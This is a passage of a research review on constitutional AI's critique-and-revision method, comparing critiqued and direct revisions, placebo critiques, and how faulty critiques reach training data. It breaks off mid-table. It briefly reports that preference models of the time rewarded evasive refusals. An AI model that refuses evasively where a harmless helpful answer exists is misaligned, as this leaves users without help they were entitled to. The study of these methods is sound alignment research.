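Even if the correction is superficial, it could work by making the model more certain about what to write. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that a general instruction does this by activating a moral "concept" in the model. In their detoxification task, toxicity settled at a low level after about six rounds. Changes in the hidden states predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall between two rounds. This correlation doesn't establish that the concept causes the change in uncertainty. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction between moral ones, the hidden states immediately shifted towards toxicity, which suggests that the latest instruction matters more than anything the model had learned about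 its earlier answers.

### From exact requests to constitutional revisions

The superficial account fits the constitutional revision requests fairly well, since most set only a general goal, such as removing all harmful content. The critique might make the process less superficial by naming the fault. But the revision requests never mention the critique, whereas Kim and colleagues tell the reviser to use it as guidance. A constitutional reviser can ignore the critique and still follow its instructions, so adherence to the critique could well be lower than these experiments suggest, even for a model that acts well on feedback.

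However, many constitutional critiques are easy to satisfy. If the complaint is that a draft helps a burglar, a refusal resolves it completely without any precise editing. Narrow complaints that a refusal wouldn't fix, such as those about a cold tone or an overlooked assumption in the user's question, are more revealing. For those, a scorer could list the requests in each critique, as Yen and colleagues' annotator does, and use direct revisions to estimate how often the model would have met them without the critique.

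More adherence may not always be better. In most of these experiments the feedback is right or nearly right, so ignoring it is a failure. But Bai and colleagues' critiques were often inaccurate, so a reviser that followed every one would sometimes make the answer worse. Some of the good revisions that came after bad critiques may have been good because the model ignored the critique. Evaluations should therefore score adherence separately for accurate and inaccurate critiques, because a reviser that follows both equally often offers no protection against a bad critic.

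## Does the model revise better with a critique than without one?

A model that follows its critique might have made the same changes without it. To find out what the critique adds, researchers have to compare revisions written after a critique with direct revisions, which the model writes without a critique. Bai and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022.

### The 2022 comparison

Bai and colleagues skipped the critique step, had models of several sizes revise their drafts directly, and compared the results with ordinary critiqued revisions. The same judge scored everything: a 52-billion-parameter preference model that they had trained on harmlessness comparisons made by people. Small models got better scores with critiques. For large models, the paper describes the result in three ways:

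- In the body text, critiques made no noticeable difference to large models.
- In the caption of the chart, the two kinds of revision performed similarly, "though critiques are always slightly better".
- In the introduction, generating critiques improves harmlessness compared with revising directly, with no mention of model size.

These statements are compatible because a gap can always favour critiques and still be too small to notice, and the small models' gains would justify the introduction's claim on average. But the introduction is misleading about the 52-billion-parameter model. The body text is the fairer summary for large models, especially since there is no significance test.

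If $h$ is the harmlessness score, the comparison estimates the average over prompts, principles and critiques of

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[h(y^1) \mid x, y^0, c^{\text{crit}}, k, c^{\text{rev}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h(y^1) \mid x, y^0, c^{\text{rev}}\right]$$

The second term assumes that skipping the critique also meant dropping the critique request, which seems likely but isn't spelled out.

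One possible reason that only small models gain is that a weak model needs to write down what is wrong before it can fix it, while a strong one can do both at once. But another result in the same paper complicates this explanation: when models had to pick the better of two answers, writing out their reasoning first helped the larger models most.

The difficulty of the task might explain the difference. About half of those comparisons were harder ones that the team wrote, mostly to test subtle kinds of harm. The faults in red-team drafts are usually obvious, and a large model can remove burglary tips without first explaining that they are harmful. Bai and colleagues suggest that critiques may help models uncover subtler harms. If so, an average over ordinary red-team prompts could easily hide the benefit.

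### What the comparison leaves in

The comparison removes the critique but keeps the principle, because the revision request restates it. Even if $\Delta$ were zero, the principle could still guide every revision through that request.

A fuller experiment would vary the critique and the principle separately:

| | Revision request states the principle | Revision request omits the principle |
|---|---|---|
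| Critique | The 2022 method | The design in *Beyond Preferences* |
| No critique | Direct revision | A bare instruction to improve the answer |

Bai and colleagues compared the two cells in the left-hand column. A critique should matter more in the right-hand column, where the reviser has no other information about the principle. Bell and colleagues also tell the reviser to refuse unsafe requests, so a proper test would have to remove that instruction or measure something more specific than safety.

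The 2022 comparison used a general harmlessness score, and the model that assigned it may have been biased. Bai and colleagues suspect that their human comparison data from that period made the preference models they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness reward evasive answers. The harmlessness model probably had the same bias. If critiques led the revising model to explain its objections instead of refusing to engage, the score might not show the improvement.

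Finally, Bai and colleagues compared the revisions, not models trained on them. They used critiqued revisions for the rest of the paper, so they had no model trained on direct revisions.

### Scores over four rounds

Bai and colleagues also scored the draft and each revision with three preference models. The harmlessness score and the score from a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons rose with every revision, while the pure helpfulness score fell.

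The fall in helpfulness is unsurprising, since a suggestion to try a food bank is less helpful to a user who asked how to shoplift. The combined score suggests that the trade-off was worthwhile, at least by the standards of the people who supplied the comparisons.

The rise in harmlessness is harder to interpret. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made only minor improvements. Bai and colleagues also warn that preference model scores become less calibrated at high values. In the usual set-up, the difference between two scores is supposed to predict how often people would prefer one answer to the other:

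$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h_A - h_B)}}$$

A score difference of 0.1, for example, should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52.5% of the time, but this doesn't hold when scores are poorly calibrated. A large model's revisions are likely to score highly with or without a critique, so a slight but consistent advantage for critiques may not reflect a difference that people would notice.

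Critiques also double the number of samples the model must generate, from four to eight over four rounds. With eight samples, the researchers could instead have run eight rounds without critiques, or generated two revisions in each of four rounds and kept the better one.

### Choosing the best critique

Saunders and colleagues did consider compute in a similar comparison at OpenAI in 2022. They trained models on human demonstrations of two ways to improve a summary that answers a question. In direct refinement, the model receives the question and answer and writes a better answer. In conditional refinement, it also receives a critique.

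One of their examples is a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out at the end to be "Minecraft Steve". The initial summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the refined summary includes this. This mistake is much easier to miss than burglary tips, so a critique can help more.

Revising with a critique (conditional refinement) appeared to beat revising without one (direct refinement) only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, although the results were noisy.

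The advantage of critiques looks weaker when both methods use similar amounts of computation. Choosing among critiques did about as well as writing eight new answers from scratch and keeping the best. Writing eight direct refinements and keeping the best was a stronger baseline, and may have done better than choosing among critiques.

Constitutional AI uses one critique per round, with no selection. Saunders and colleagues saw no advantage under that condition, so the 2022 result for large models is roughly what their experiment would predict.

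OpenAI and Anthropic got different results for small models. At OpenAI, small models gained little or nothing from refinement, with or without critiques, and did especially badly with critiques when the researchers didn't let them keep the original answer. At Anthropic, the small models were the ones that benefited from critiques. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a small model can probably tell that theft is wrong more easily than it can find a missing detail in a story. A bad critique of a summary might then lead to a worse revision than no critique.

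*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer comparison of refinement with and without a critique. Five Llama models answered 2,500 prompts covering dialogue, summarisation, question answering, maths and coding, then refined their answers either directly or with a critique from a separate critic model. GPT-4 compared each refined answer with the original, and a tie counted as half a win.

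| How the model revised | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| Directly | 72.6% |
| With critiques from five small critics, before further training | 63.6% to 75.8% |
| With the same critics, trained to write critiques that a judge prefers | 72.3% to 74.2% |
| With the same critics, trained to write critiques that lead to better revisions | 78.8% to 84.3% |

Before the extra training, only two of the five critics led to better revisions than revising without a critique. The worst critic, UltraCM-13B, was a specialist critique model, and revisions based on its critiques were 9 percentage points behind those made without one. Training the critics to write critiques that a judge prefers made them barely better than no critique.

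The most successful training used a reward that Yu and colleagues call critique utility. For a critique $k$, it is the probability that a judge prefers the revision to the draft:

$$\text{CU}(k) = P(y^1 \succ y^0 \mid x, y^0, k)$$

All five critics beat direct refinement after this training. Llama 3 70B, a large critic, did well without it, reaching 82.2%. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a critic trained by reinforcement learning did better than the Self-Refine loop on school maths problems. Critiques can therefore help, but Anthropic's model in 2022 had no such training. None of these comparisons covers harmful answers, whose faults are usually easier to find.

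### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared revision with and without feedback. Their results give a rough upper limit on what a critique could add, because the model that wrote the feedback had also planted the error and could identify it exactly. They varied how much the feedback revealed, and the table shows how often each model fixed the error.

| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
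|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The text of the same paper puts Qwen's success rate at 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with a full explanation. The researchers tested the two weaker signals on a smaller sample, which may be part of the reason for the mismatch.)

Feedback helped the small model much more than the large one, as critiques did in 2022. The large model gained more from feedback on real conversations than on planted errors, resolving 70% of complaints without seeing them and 89% when it saw them. The small model's rate on real conversations rose from 26% to 53%, a somewhat smaller gain than on planted errors. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because the judge agreed only weakly with people on real complaints.

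Direct revision in constitutional AI is closer to the second row of the table than to the first. A request to remove all harmful content strongly implies that the draft contains some, which is usually true when a helpful-only model has responded to a red-team prompt. The request therefore already gives the model the most basic feedback, that the draft has a problem, and lists the kinds of problem to look for. A critique could add what the specific problem is, but the model has to identify it from the same draft and may be wrong.

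*RefineBench* (2025) suggests that models have more trouble finding faults in their answers than fixing them. It contains 1,000 problems from 11 domains, each with a checklist for scoring the answer. Most models gained little from five rounds of refining their answers without feedback, but improved considerably with it. Without the checklist, they struggled to tell what needed work. A revision request that lists harms should make faults easier to find.

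The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues also raises the possibility that the 2022 judge missed some improvements made with critiques. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred it little more than half the time for the large model, but 80.9% of the time for the small one. The researchers attribute this to the large model and the judge being closer in ability, so errors the large model couldn't fix alone were also hard for the judge to spot.

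Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter judge was likewise much larger than the small models it scored, but no larger than the biggest, so it could have detected a real benefit from critiques in small models and missed one in large models. This is speculative. The judge had learned from human comparisons, which should help it detect harms that a reviser misses, and harm in a reply to a red-team prompt is generally easier to see than a reversed condition in code.

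### The pull of the default answer

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model with no new information mostly generates another answer, influenced by the first, rather than finding and correcting errors. This may explain how a model can fix a draft without a critique.

Models and people answered a question, then received an earlier answer that they could keep or change. One task was to guess a film review's star rating from 1 to 10. Another was a maths task in which they chose which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer. The table shows the models' results before and after self-revision, and the human annotators' average.

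| | Rating error (lower is better) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6% → 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9% → 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1% → 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8% → 95.3% |
| People | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0% → 88.0% |

Every model got worse at the ratings, and repeated runs confirmed that this wasn't chance. Maths accuracy hardly changed. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same general pattern.

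The researchers think the ratings drifted towards each model's default, the kind of rating it tends to give regardless of the review, but they note that other mechanisms could produce the same data. Their prompt is also partly responsible, because it presents the earlier answer as another annotator's and has the model agree or disagree. When they reran the ratings task and told the models to revise only after identifying a specific error, the models changed fewer answers and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

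Tao and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. A model produces its draft from the prompt plus some randomness, so once we know the prompt, the draft carries no extra information about the target answer $y^*$. The same reasoning applies to a critique that the model writes itself:

$$I(y^*;\, y^0 \mid x) = 0, \qquad I(y^*;\, k \mid x, y^0, c) = 0$$

Self-critique might still help. Most people do better at long multiplication if they write down the intermediate steps, even though the question fully determines the answer. A critique might similarly give the model room to work out something it could in principle have known already, but this has to be tested.

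### Does this explain direct revision?

Drifting towards the model's default can improve a draft that is worse than that default. Tao and colleagues saw this when models revised ratings made by other models and by people. The revisions usually made the other models' ratings worse but often improved the people's, which had started out less accurate. The models didn't need to understand what was wrong with a rating to improve it.

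We can sketch the idea with a simple model. Let $h_0$ be the harmlessness of the draft and $d$ that of the default answer, and suppose each revision closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap. After $n$ rounds,

$$h_n = d - (1-\lambda)^n (d - h_0)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the first round closes 80% of the gap and the second another 16%. Harmlessness rises with each round, mostly in the first, much as Bai and colleagues observed. A model that actually located and fixed faults could easily produce the same curve, so the fit is suggestive at best.

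The default that revisions are pulled towards must be what the model writes when an instruction calls for a harmless answer and the worked examples show what one looks like. That is typically a refusal with some advice, which the model can write without diagnosing what is wrong with the draft. The default can't be a helpful-only model's ordinary answer to a red-team prompt, because that is the harmful draft, and answering the prompt again would probably produce something equally bad.

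On this account, the principle gives the model new information, because the model had no principle when it wrote the draft. Direct revisions do well because the revision request contains that information. The same model writes the critique from the same draft and principle, so the critique adds little if the model can already act on the request. This account fits the 2022 result for large models well, but the small models' gains suggest that writing a critique first can still help.

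Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model the red-team prompt and the revision request's description of a good answer, without any draft. If the new answers were as harmless as direct revisions, the model would not need the draft either, and "revision" would be a misleading name. The results from *Reflect* point in this direction. Bell and colleagues put the constitution in the prompt for the draft, and most of the improvement came before any critique.

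A preference for default answers would help less with the narrower principles. The default harmless answer may be too blunt to satisfy the principle about warmth, or may miss a harmful assumption in the user's question. Critiques might be worth the extra step in those cases, but a general harmlessness score is unlikely to show the benefit.

### Tasks with right answers

To correct a wrong answer in maths, a model has to identify the error and then find the right answer. Making the answer more typical isn't enough, because if the draft came from the model's usual distribution of answers, another draw from that distribution is correct about as often as the draft.

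Tao and colleagues measured these two abilities separately. On the maths task, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect some errors, but this didn't raise their accuracy. On the ratings, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6.

The researchers then told the models whether each maths answer was right. Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out its wrong answer and guessed among the rest should correct a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at chance and the other two corrected only about 17%. Accuracy was still 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than with self-revision for all five models, and much of that gain came from leaving right answers unchanged.

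Harmful drafts are easier to fix than wrong answers in the maths task. The maths task has only one right option, but there are many acceptable ways to decline to help a burglar. Even if the model has no information except that its draft is harmful, almost any different response will be an improvement. Direct revision can therefore work well on harmful drafts even if the same model is poor at correcting its maths.

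Self-critique can help on tasks with right answers. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains on planning problems. Accuracy rose from 55.2% at the first step to 64.0% at the eleventh, even in a version that omitted a three-step instruction. The model did best when it criticised each plan several times and voted on whether the plan was correct.

Planning may suit self-critique because checking each step of a plan against fixed rules is often easier than finding a plan that works. In planning, the model tries again if it judges its plan wrong, whereas the 2022 constitutional AI method requires a revision even if the model's critique finds no fault.

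Sarcasm detection also has labelled answers, but no such rules to check an answer against. In *ProCrit* (2026), a model that revised its own judgements without outside feedback did substantially worse than if it had kept its first answer. This result looks more like the one for film ratings than the one for planning problems. Having a labelled answer apparently matters less than having a reliable way to check for the correct one.

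### No repeat on current models

No replication of constitutional AI from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 2022 comparison. Several have run critique and revision on newer models, but they compare the results with something other than direct revision:

- Zhang compared a fully trained Llama 3-8B model with one that had only learned to follow instructions. The success rate of attacks fell from 71% to 42%, but the method also included a stage of preference training.
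- Menke and Tan compared critiqued revisions with the drafts. Their revision prompt tells the model to refuse if the question is harmful, so direct revisions might have done just as well.
- Delage and colleagues compared the 2022 method with the drafts and with their own method, which also uses critiques.
- In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues retrained Olmo-3-7B with the 2022 method as a baseline. Judges preferred their own model's answers about 77% of the time on principles it hadn't seen in training, but both methods include critiques.

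These results show that the whole procedure can make answers less harmful, but not how much of the improvement would remain without the critique. The evidence on the critique's effect in large models therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model of 2022, which is far less capable than current models.

Repeating the comparison would take little extra work, since researchers who already have the drafts and critiqued revisions need only sample direct revisions of the same drafts. They should include drafts with subtle faults, because a capable model is least likely to need a critique when the harm is obvious, and they should score each revision on the cited principle. They should also give both methods the same amount of compute, which means comparing critiqued revisions with the best of several direct revisions instead of a single attempt.

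## Does the content of the critique matter, or only its presence?

Revisions made after a critique may be better than direct revisions even if the critique's content has no effect. Any critique adds text to the model's context, allows more computation before the revision, and signals that the draft has a problem. Deleting the critique, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022, removes these effects along with the content. A more precise test keeps a critique in place and changes what it is about.

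If $S$ is the average score of the revisions, the benefit of a real critique has two parts:

$$S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{none}} = (S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{generic}}) + (S_{\text{generic}} - S_{\text{none}})$$

The first bracket is the benefit of specific content, and the second is the benefit of having any critique at all. A generic critique can be a fixed sentence. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it."

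Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can be very effective. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave six models another try at questions about cause and effect that they had got wrong. Four of the models corrected about 90% or more of their errors with only that feedback, and a critique of their causal reasoning added little. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, corrected only 31% and 25% of their errors without the critique, but 91% and 78% with it.

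The length of a message also matters. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small agents that repeat an action they have just seen fail. Part of the failure message's apparent effect came from its being longer than the neutral message used for comparison. Controlling for length reduced the estimated effect of the message's meaning from 2.84 to 2.43.

### Specific, generic or no feedback

*Self-Refine* (2023) contains an early comparison of this kind, made with the revision loop that Bell and colleagues later adapted for constitutions. The models received specific feedback, generic feedback or none, and could revise in all three cases. For code, specific feedback might be to avoid repeated calculations in a loop, while generic feedback might be to make the code more efficient.

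| Task | Specific | Generic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9 on the coding task. Revising without feedback added about 0.9 points, generic feedback added another 1.2, and specific feedback another 1.5. For acronyms, most of the benefit came from having any feedback, whether generic or specific. Specific feedback was much better than generic feedback only for sentiment reversal.

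The generic feedback in these tests still stated a goal, much as a constitutional revision request does, so the gap between the first two columns roughly indicates what a critique might add to such a request.

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found no benefit from the content of the critique. GPT-4 had to colour 100 graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour. It succeeded on 16% at the first attempt. A program then checked each answer, and the model could retry up to 15 times.

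GPT-4 solved roughly 40% of the graph-colouring problems whether the checking program told it only that its answer was wrong, named one error or listed them all. It did about as well with its own feedback, which often described connections that didn't exist, as long as the program decided when to stop. Fifteen separate answers with no feedback also got 40%, so the improvement seems to have come entirely from retrying. But GPT-4 was a poor judge of colourings, accepting only 2 of 100 correct ones, so it may have been unable to use the information in the feedback.

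### Training with the wrong critique

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the cleanest critique swaps. A large teacher model critiques a smaller student's answer and writes a better one. The student learns to produce the better answer from the problem, its own answer and the critique, but at test time it receives only the problem.

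The swap used three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems, with the same student answers and target answers in each. One version had the original critiques, another had real critiques taken from unrelated problems, and the third repeated one sentence: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The table shows the percentage of test problems the student solved after training on each version, averaged over three training runs.

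| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Specific, from another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |
| Generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |

Training on relevant critiques gave the best scores on the three harder tests, and training on irrelevant critiques, taken from other problems, gave worse scores than training on the generic sentence. On AMC23, the student trained on irrelevant critiques scored below the 22.5% it had reached before training. So the content of the critiques affected what the student learned.

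Some of these gaps are small. Relevant critiques beat generic ones by little more than one problem out of 30 on AIME24 and by two out of 40 on AMC23. The gap between relevant and irrelevant critiques on AMC23 is more convincing, at about five problems.

All three versions tied on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because the model already solved 85.3% of them before training. A researcher who had used only that test might have concluded that the critique's content was irrelevant. The 2022 harmlessness scores for large models could also hide an effect of content.

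The result only partly applies to constitutional AI. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues varied the critiques in the training data and kept the target answers fixed, whereas Anthropic's training data contained no critiques. The swap shows that a model can learn from what a critique is about, but it doesn't test whether a relevant critique leads to a better revision.

### Placebo feedback on failed code

İşcan has run two placebo-controlled tests of revision itself, on small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used 290 cases in which all eight of a model's earlier programs had failed the visible tests. The model got four more attempts under each condition. A case counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

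In one condition, the model received its failed program along with facts from running it, such as what went wrong on a particular input. In the placebo condition, it received the same program with the same number of generic bullet points. The model did better with the facts by a net 15 cases, a statistically significant difference, so the content mattered when the model could see its failed program.

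However, the model solved 26 cases when given its failed program and the facts, and the same number when it started afresh with neither. The reported differences imply that it solved only 8 with the failed program alone and 11 with the placebo. The facts seem to have made up for the harm of showing the model its own bad code. In a small separate sample, the placebo did better than the facts, so the finding isn't secure.

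İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, then tested a system that learns from errors and uses them to guide repairs, with the experimental arms and success thresholds registered in advance. One part of the experiment put the error information in the prompt, and the other used it to train an add-on to the model's weights. Each arm had four attempts at the same 40 difficult tasks.

| Error information | Arm | Tasks solved |
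|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Real error content | 10 |
| In the prompt | Same layout, content removed | 12 |
| In the prompt | Errors from another task | 8 |
| In the prompt | System without live learning | 7 |
| In the weights | Trained on real errors | 8 |
| In the weights | Trained on errors shuffled between tasks | 10 |
| In the weights | No add-on | 8 |

The registered rules required real content in the prompt to produce at least five more solved tasks than each placebo. It produced two fewer than the empty placebo and two more than the mismatched one. With the content in the weights, the required margin was at least four tasks in both comparisons, but the result was a tie in one and two fewer solved tasks in the other. "Solved" means only that a program passed the visible tests, since the plan was to run the hidden tests only after a success.

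Forty tasks are too few to show that content doesn't matter. A paired test uses only the tasks that one arm solved and the other didn't, and there were at most eight of these in any comparison. Real and mismatched errors in the prompt, for example, differed on six tasks, with four in favour of real errors. The chances of doing at least as well as 6–0 or 5–1 by luck are

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.016, \qquad 7\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.109$$

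Only winning all six tasks would have been significant at the usual 5% level. Even if real content would win three out of four such tasks in the long run, it would win all six only about 18% of the time. İşcan likewise says the results aren't evidence that the arms are equivalent. The larger experiment is better evidence, and it mildly favours content.

### A critique of another answer

A critique can be relevant to the problem even if it wasn't written for the draft being revised. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which then revised them. They repeated this up to 16 times per question and counted the question as a success if any final answer was right.

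For each question, they also took one critique from the 16 runs and reused it for all 16 drafts. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, when such critiques existed. The table shows success rates on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as length limits.

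| Method | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 fresh answers, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Each draft with its own critique | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One "best" critique for all drafts | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random critique for all drafts | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One "worst" critique for all drafts | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, the worst critiques did no better than no critiques, so the whole benefit came from critique quality. On IFEval, even the worst critiques were associated with a gain of 10 percentage points. Most of that gain may come from revising at all, because the comparison without critiques used fresh answers rather than revisions.

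The best critiques helped with drafts they weren't written for. Jin and colleagues suggest that such critiques give general guidance, for example by pointing out a missing constraint. But they chose these critiques by checking which answers were correct, and on a multiple-choice question, a critique that names the right option would help with any draft. Every reused critique was also written for a draft answering the same question, unlike the irrelevant critiques in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' experiment.

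The differences in IFEval scores between critiques may partly be noise. With one run per question, there is only one critique to choose from, so the four methods with critiques should score the same apart from chance. Their scores ranged from 68.3% to 73.8%, a wider spread than after 16 runs. Either chance plays a large part or the researchers chose from a bigger pool than they describe.

### Where content made a difference

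Content mattered most when the critique contained information that the reviser lacked and could use. İşcan's models couldn't see what had happened when their programs ran, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' student model learned from a much larger teacher. Content made little or no difference when the model couldn't use it, which may have been the case with the graphs. The same was true when the model didn't need it, as with GSM8K and the four models that corrected themselves once told they were wrong.

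A constitutional critique has no such outside source, because the model writes it about its own draft. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) offers some evidence from reasoning problems on whether such critiques can still be useful. It measures how a critique changes the probabilities a model assigns to the words of an existing solution, then subtracts the effect of a critique taken from elsewhere.

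Real critiques had a larger effect at the faulty sentences than borrowed ones did on all three tasks. The results were weaker when two Olmo models used their own critiques. The 32-billion-parameter model's critiques picked out the errors on all three tasks but pushed the model towards a correction on only one. The 7-billion-parameter model's critiques picked out errors on two tasks. A model's own critique can therefore contain usable information, at least when the model is good enough at finding faults.

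### The missing experiment with a constitution

Nobody appears to have published a swap test of constitutional critiques as of December 2026. The experiment would keep the prompt, the draft and the revision request fixed, and change only the critique. Take the parking draft, with its tyre-slashing advice and sexist joke, and the revision request from the principle about misogyny. The arms would be:

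| Critique | Example |
|---|---|
| Written for the cited principle | The joke about women drivers is a sexist stereotype. |
| Written for another principle | Slashing someone's tyres is a crime. |
| Generic | The reply has problems and needs rewriting. |
| None | The model receives only the revision request. |

Let $S_i(k)$ be the average score on the cited principle $i$ after critique $k$, and let $j$ be the other principle. The effects of content and presence are then

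$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = S_i(k_i) - S_i(k_j), \qquad \Delta_{\text{presence}} = S_i(k_{\text{generic}}) - S_i(\varnothing)$$

The researchers should also score the revisions on principle $j$. As in the earlier mismatch test, if the model drops the tyre advice more often after the critique about crime than after the generic critique, the critique's content influenced the revision.

The draft needs two real faults, as this one has, so that both specific critiques are true. Otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of relevance from the effect of accuracy. The critiques should also be about the same length. They should all follow the same neutral critique request, because Anthropic's own requests restate the principle.

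The two principles must be clearly different. In *Feedback That Backfires*, the placebo was a failed action that shared most of its words with the scored action, so it reproduced part of the effect it was meant to rule out. Using two of Anthropic's general principles about harm would cause the same problem. A judge could check the critiques before the experiment starts. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did this, real critiques averaged 4.26 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 1.74 for generic ones and 1.00 for those from unrelated problems.

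To avoid a ceiling like the one on GSM8K, researchers should choose drafts with faults that direct revision fairly often fails to fix. They would also need far more cases than İşcan's 40. If two arms give different results on 20% of drafts and the matching critique does better on 65% of those, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 85 drafts on which the arms differ, or roughly 425 drafts in total.

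Kim and colleagues already use part of this design for writing tasks. To train a critic, they sample several critiques of the same draft, have the same model revise it using each one, and reward the critiques that lead to the intended improvement. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way did better than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. The content of a critique evidently matters in open-ended writing, although a judge model provides the reward and the method doesn't use a constitution.

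Among studies that do use a constitution, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* comes closest to testing whether the critique's content matters. To find out whether their trained models revised better than models they had only prompted to critique and revise, or just more often, Bell and colleagues compared answers only where both models had revised. A judge preferred the trained models' answers in 55% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, though for two of the five the margin of error included 50%. Training could have improved the critiques, the revisions or both. Giving each model the other's critiques would help show which.

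## What reaches the trained model, and does a wrong critique matter?

Because the researchers discarded the critiques before training in 2022, their method has a simple defence: if the revisions are good, it doesn't matter whether the critiques are. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to this view. It gives the condition for constitutional AI to succeed as

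$$R(f_{\text{rev}}(y)) > R(y)$$

where $y$ is the draft, $f_{\text{rev}}$ turns it into a revision, and $R$ is an alignment score. The survey first defines the revision as a function of the draft and the critique, but the critique is missing from the condition. A revision that follows a false critique passes as long as it scores higher than the draft.

That is a low bar when the draft is terrible. The fourth grocery revision lost its warning about the law after a dubious critique, yet it is still far better than a guide to shoplifting. To find the cost of a false critique $k$, we'd have to compare the revision with what the model would have written after a true one, $k^*$:

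$$\text{cost}(k) = \mathbb{E}[R(y^1) \mid k^*] - \mathbb{E}[R(y^1) \mid k]$$

The loss from a wrong critique can be large even if both revisions are better than the draft. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin and colleagues found that low-quality critiques reduced the benefit of revising, and that the worst ones eliminated it on hard science questions.

The harm from a wrong critique also depends on how easily the reviser can ignore it. The 2022 reviser could instead follow the principle in its revision request. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell and colleagues required the reviser to use only the critique, then fine-tuned a Mistral model on the prompts and revised answers. If their critic lists a bad change among its "required changes", the reviser has no principle to check it against, and the bad change can end up in the training data.

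### The 2022 model after supervised training

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They used more than 18,000 of these choices to calculate Elo scores, chess-style ratings in which a higher score means more expected wins.

The model trained on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. They suspect that this lowered the harmlessness score of the model trained on human labels, which was often evasive, so its lead over the model trained on revisions might have been larger under different instructions.

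So the revisions taught the new model to be less harmful despite any flaws in the critiques. We can't tell whether better critiques would have closed the remaining gap with the model trained on human labels, because that model had gone through reinforcement learning, while the model trained on revisions had only imitated examples. After its own reinforcement learning stage, the constitutional model became significantly more harmless than both.

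The second stage may not correct faults from the first. It starts from the model trained on revisions, which also writes the pairs of answers that another model compares. If the revisions usually omitted a useful warning, both answers in a pair may omit it too, and then choosing between them can't restore it.

### Emojis in the revisions

Zhang found a fault that seems to have passed from the revisions into the trained model. In the Llama 3-8B replication, Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 final revisions, then trained it on 5,000 preference pairs. The table compares the finished model with a version trained only to follow instructions. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a judge model scores out of 10.

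| Measure | Instruction-tuned model | After constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 71% | 42% |
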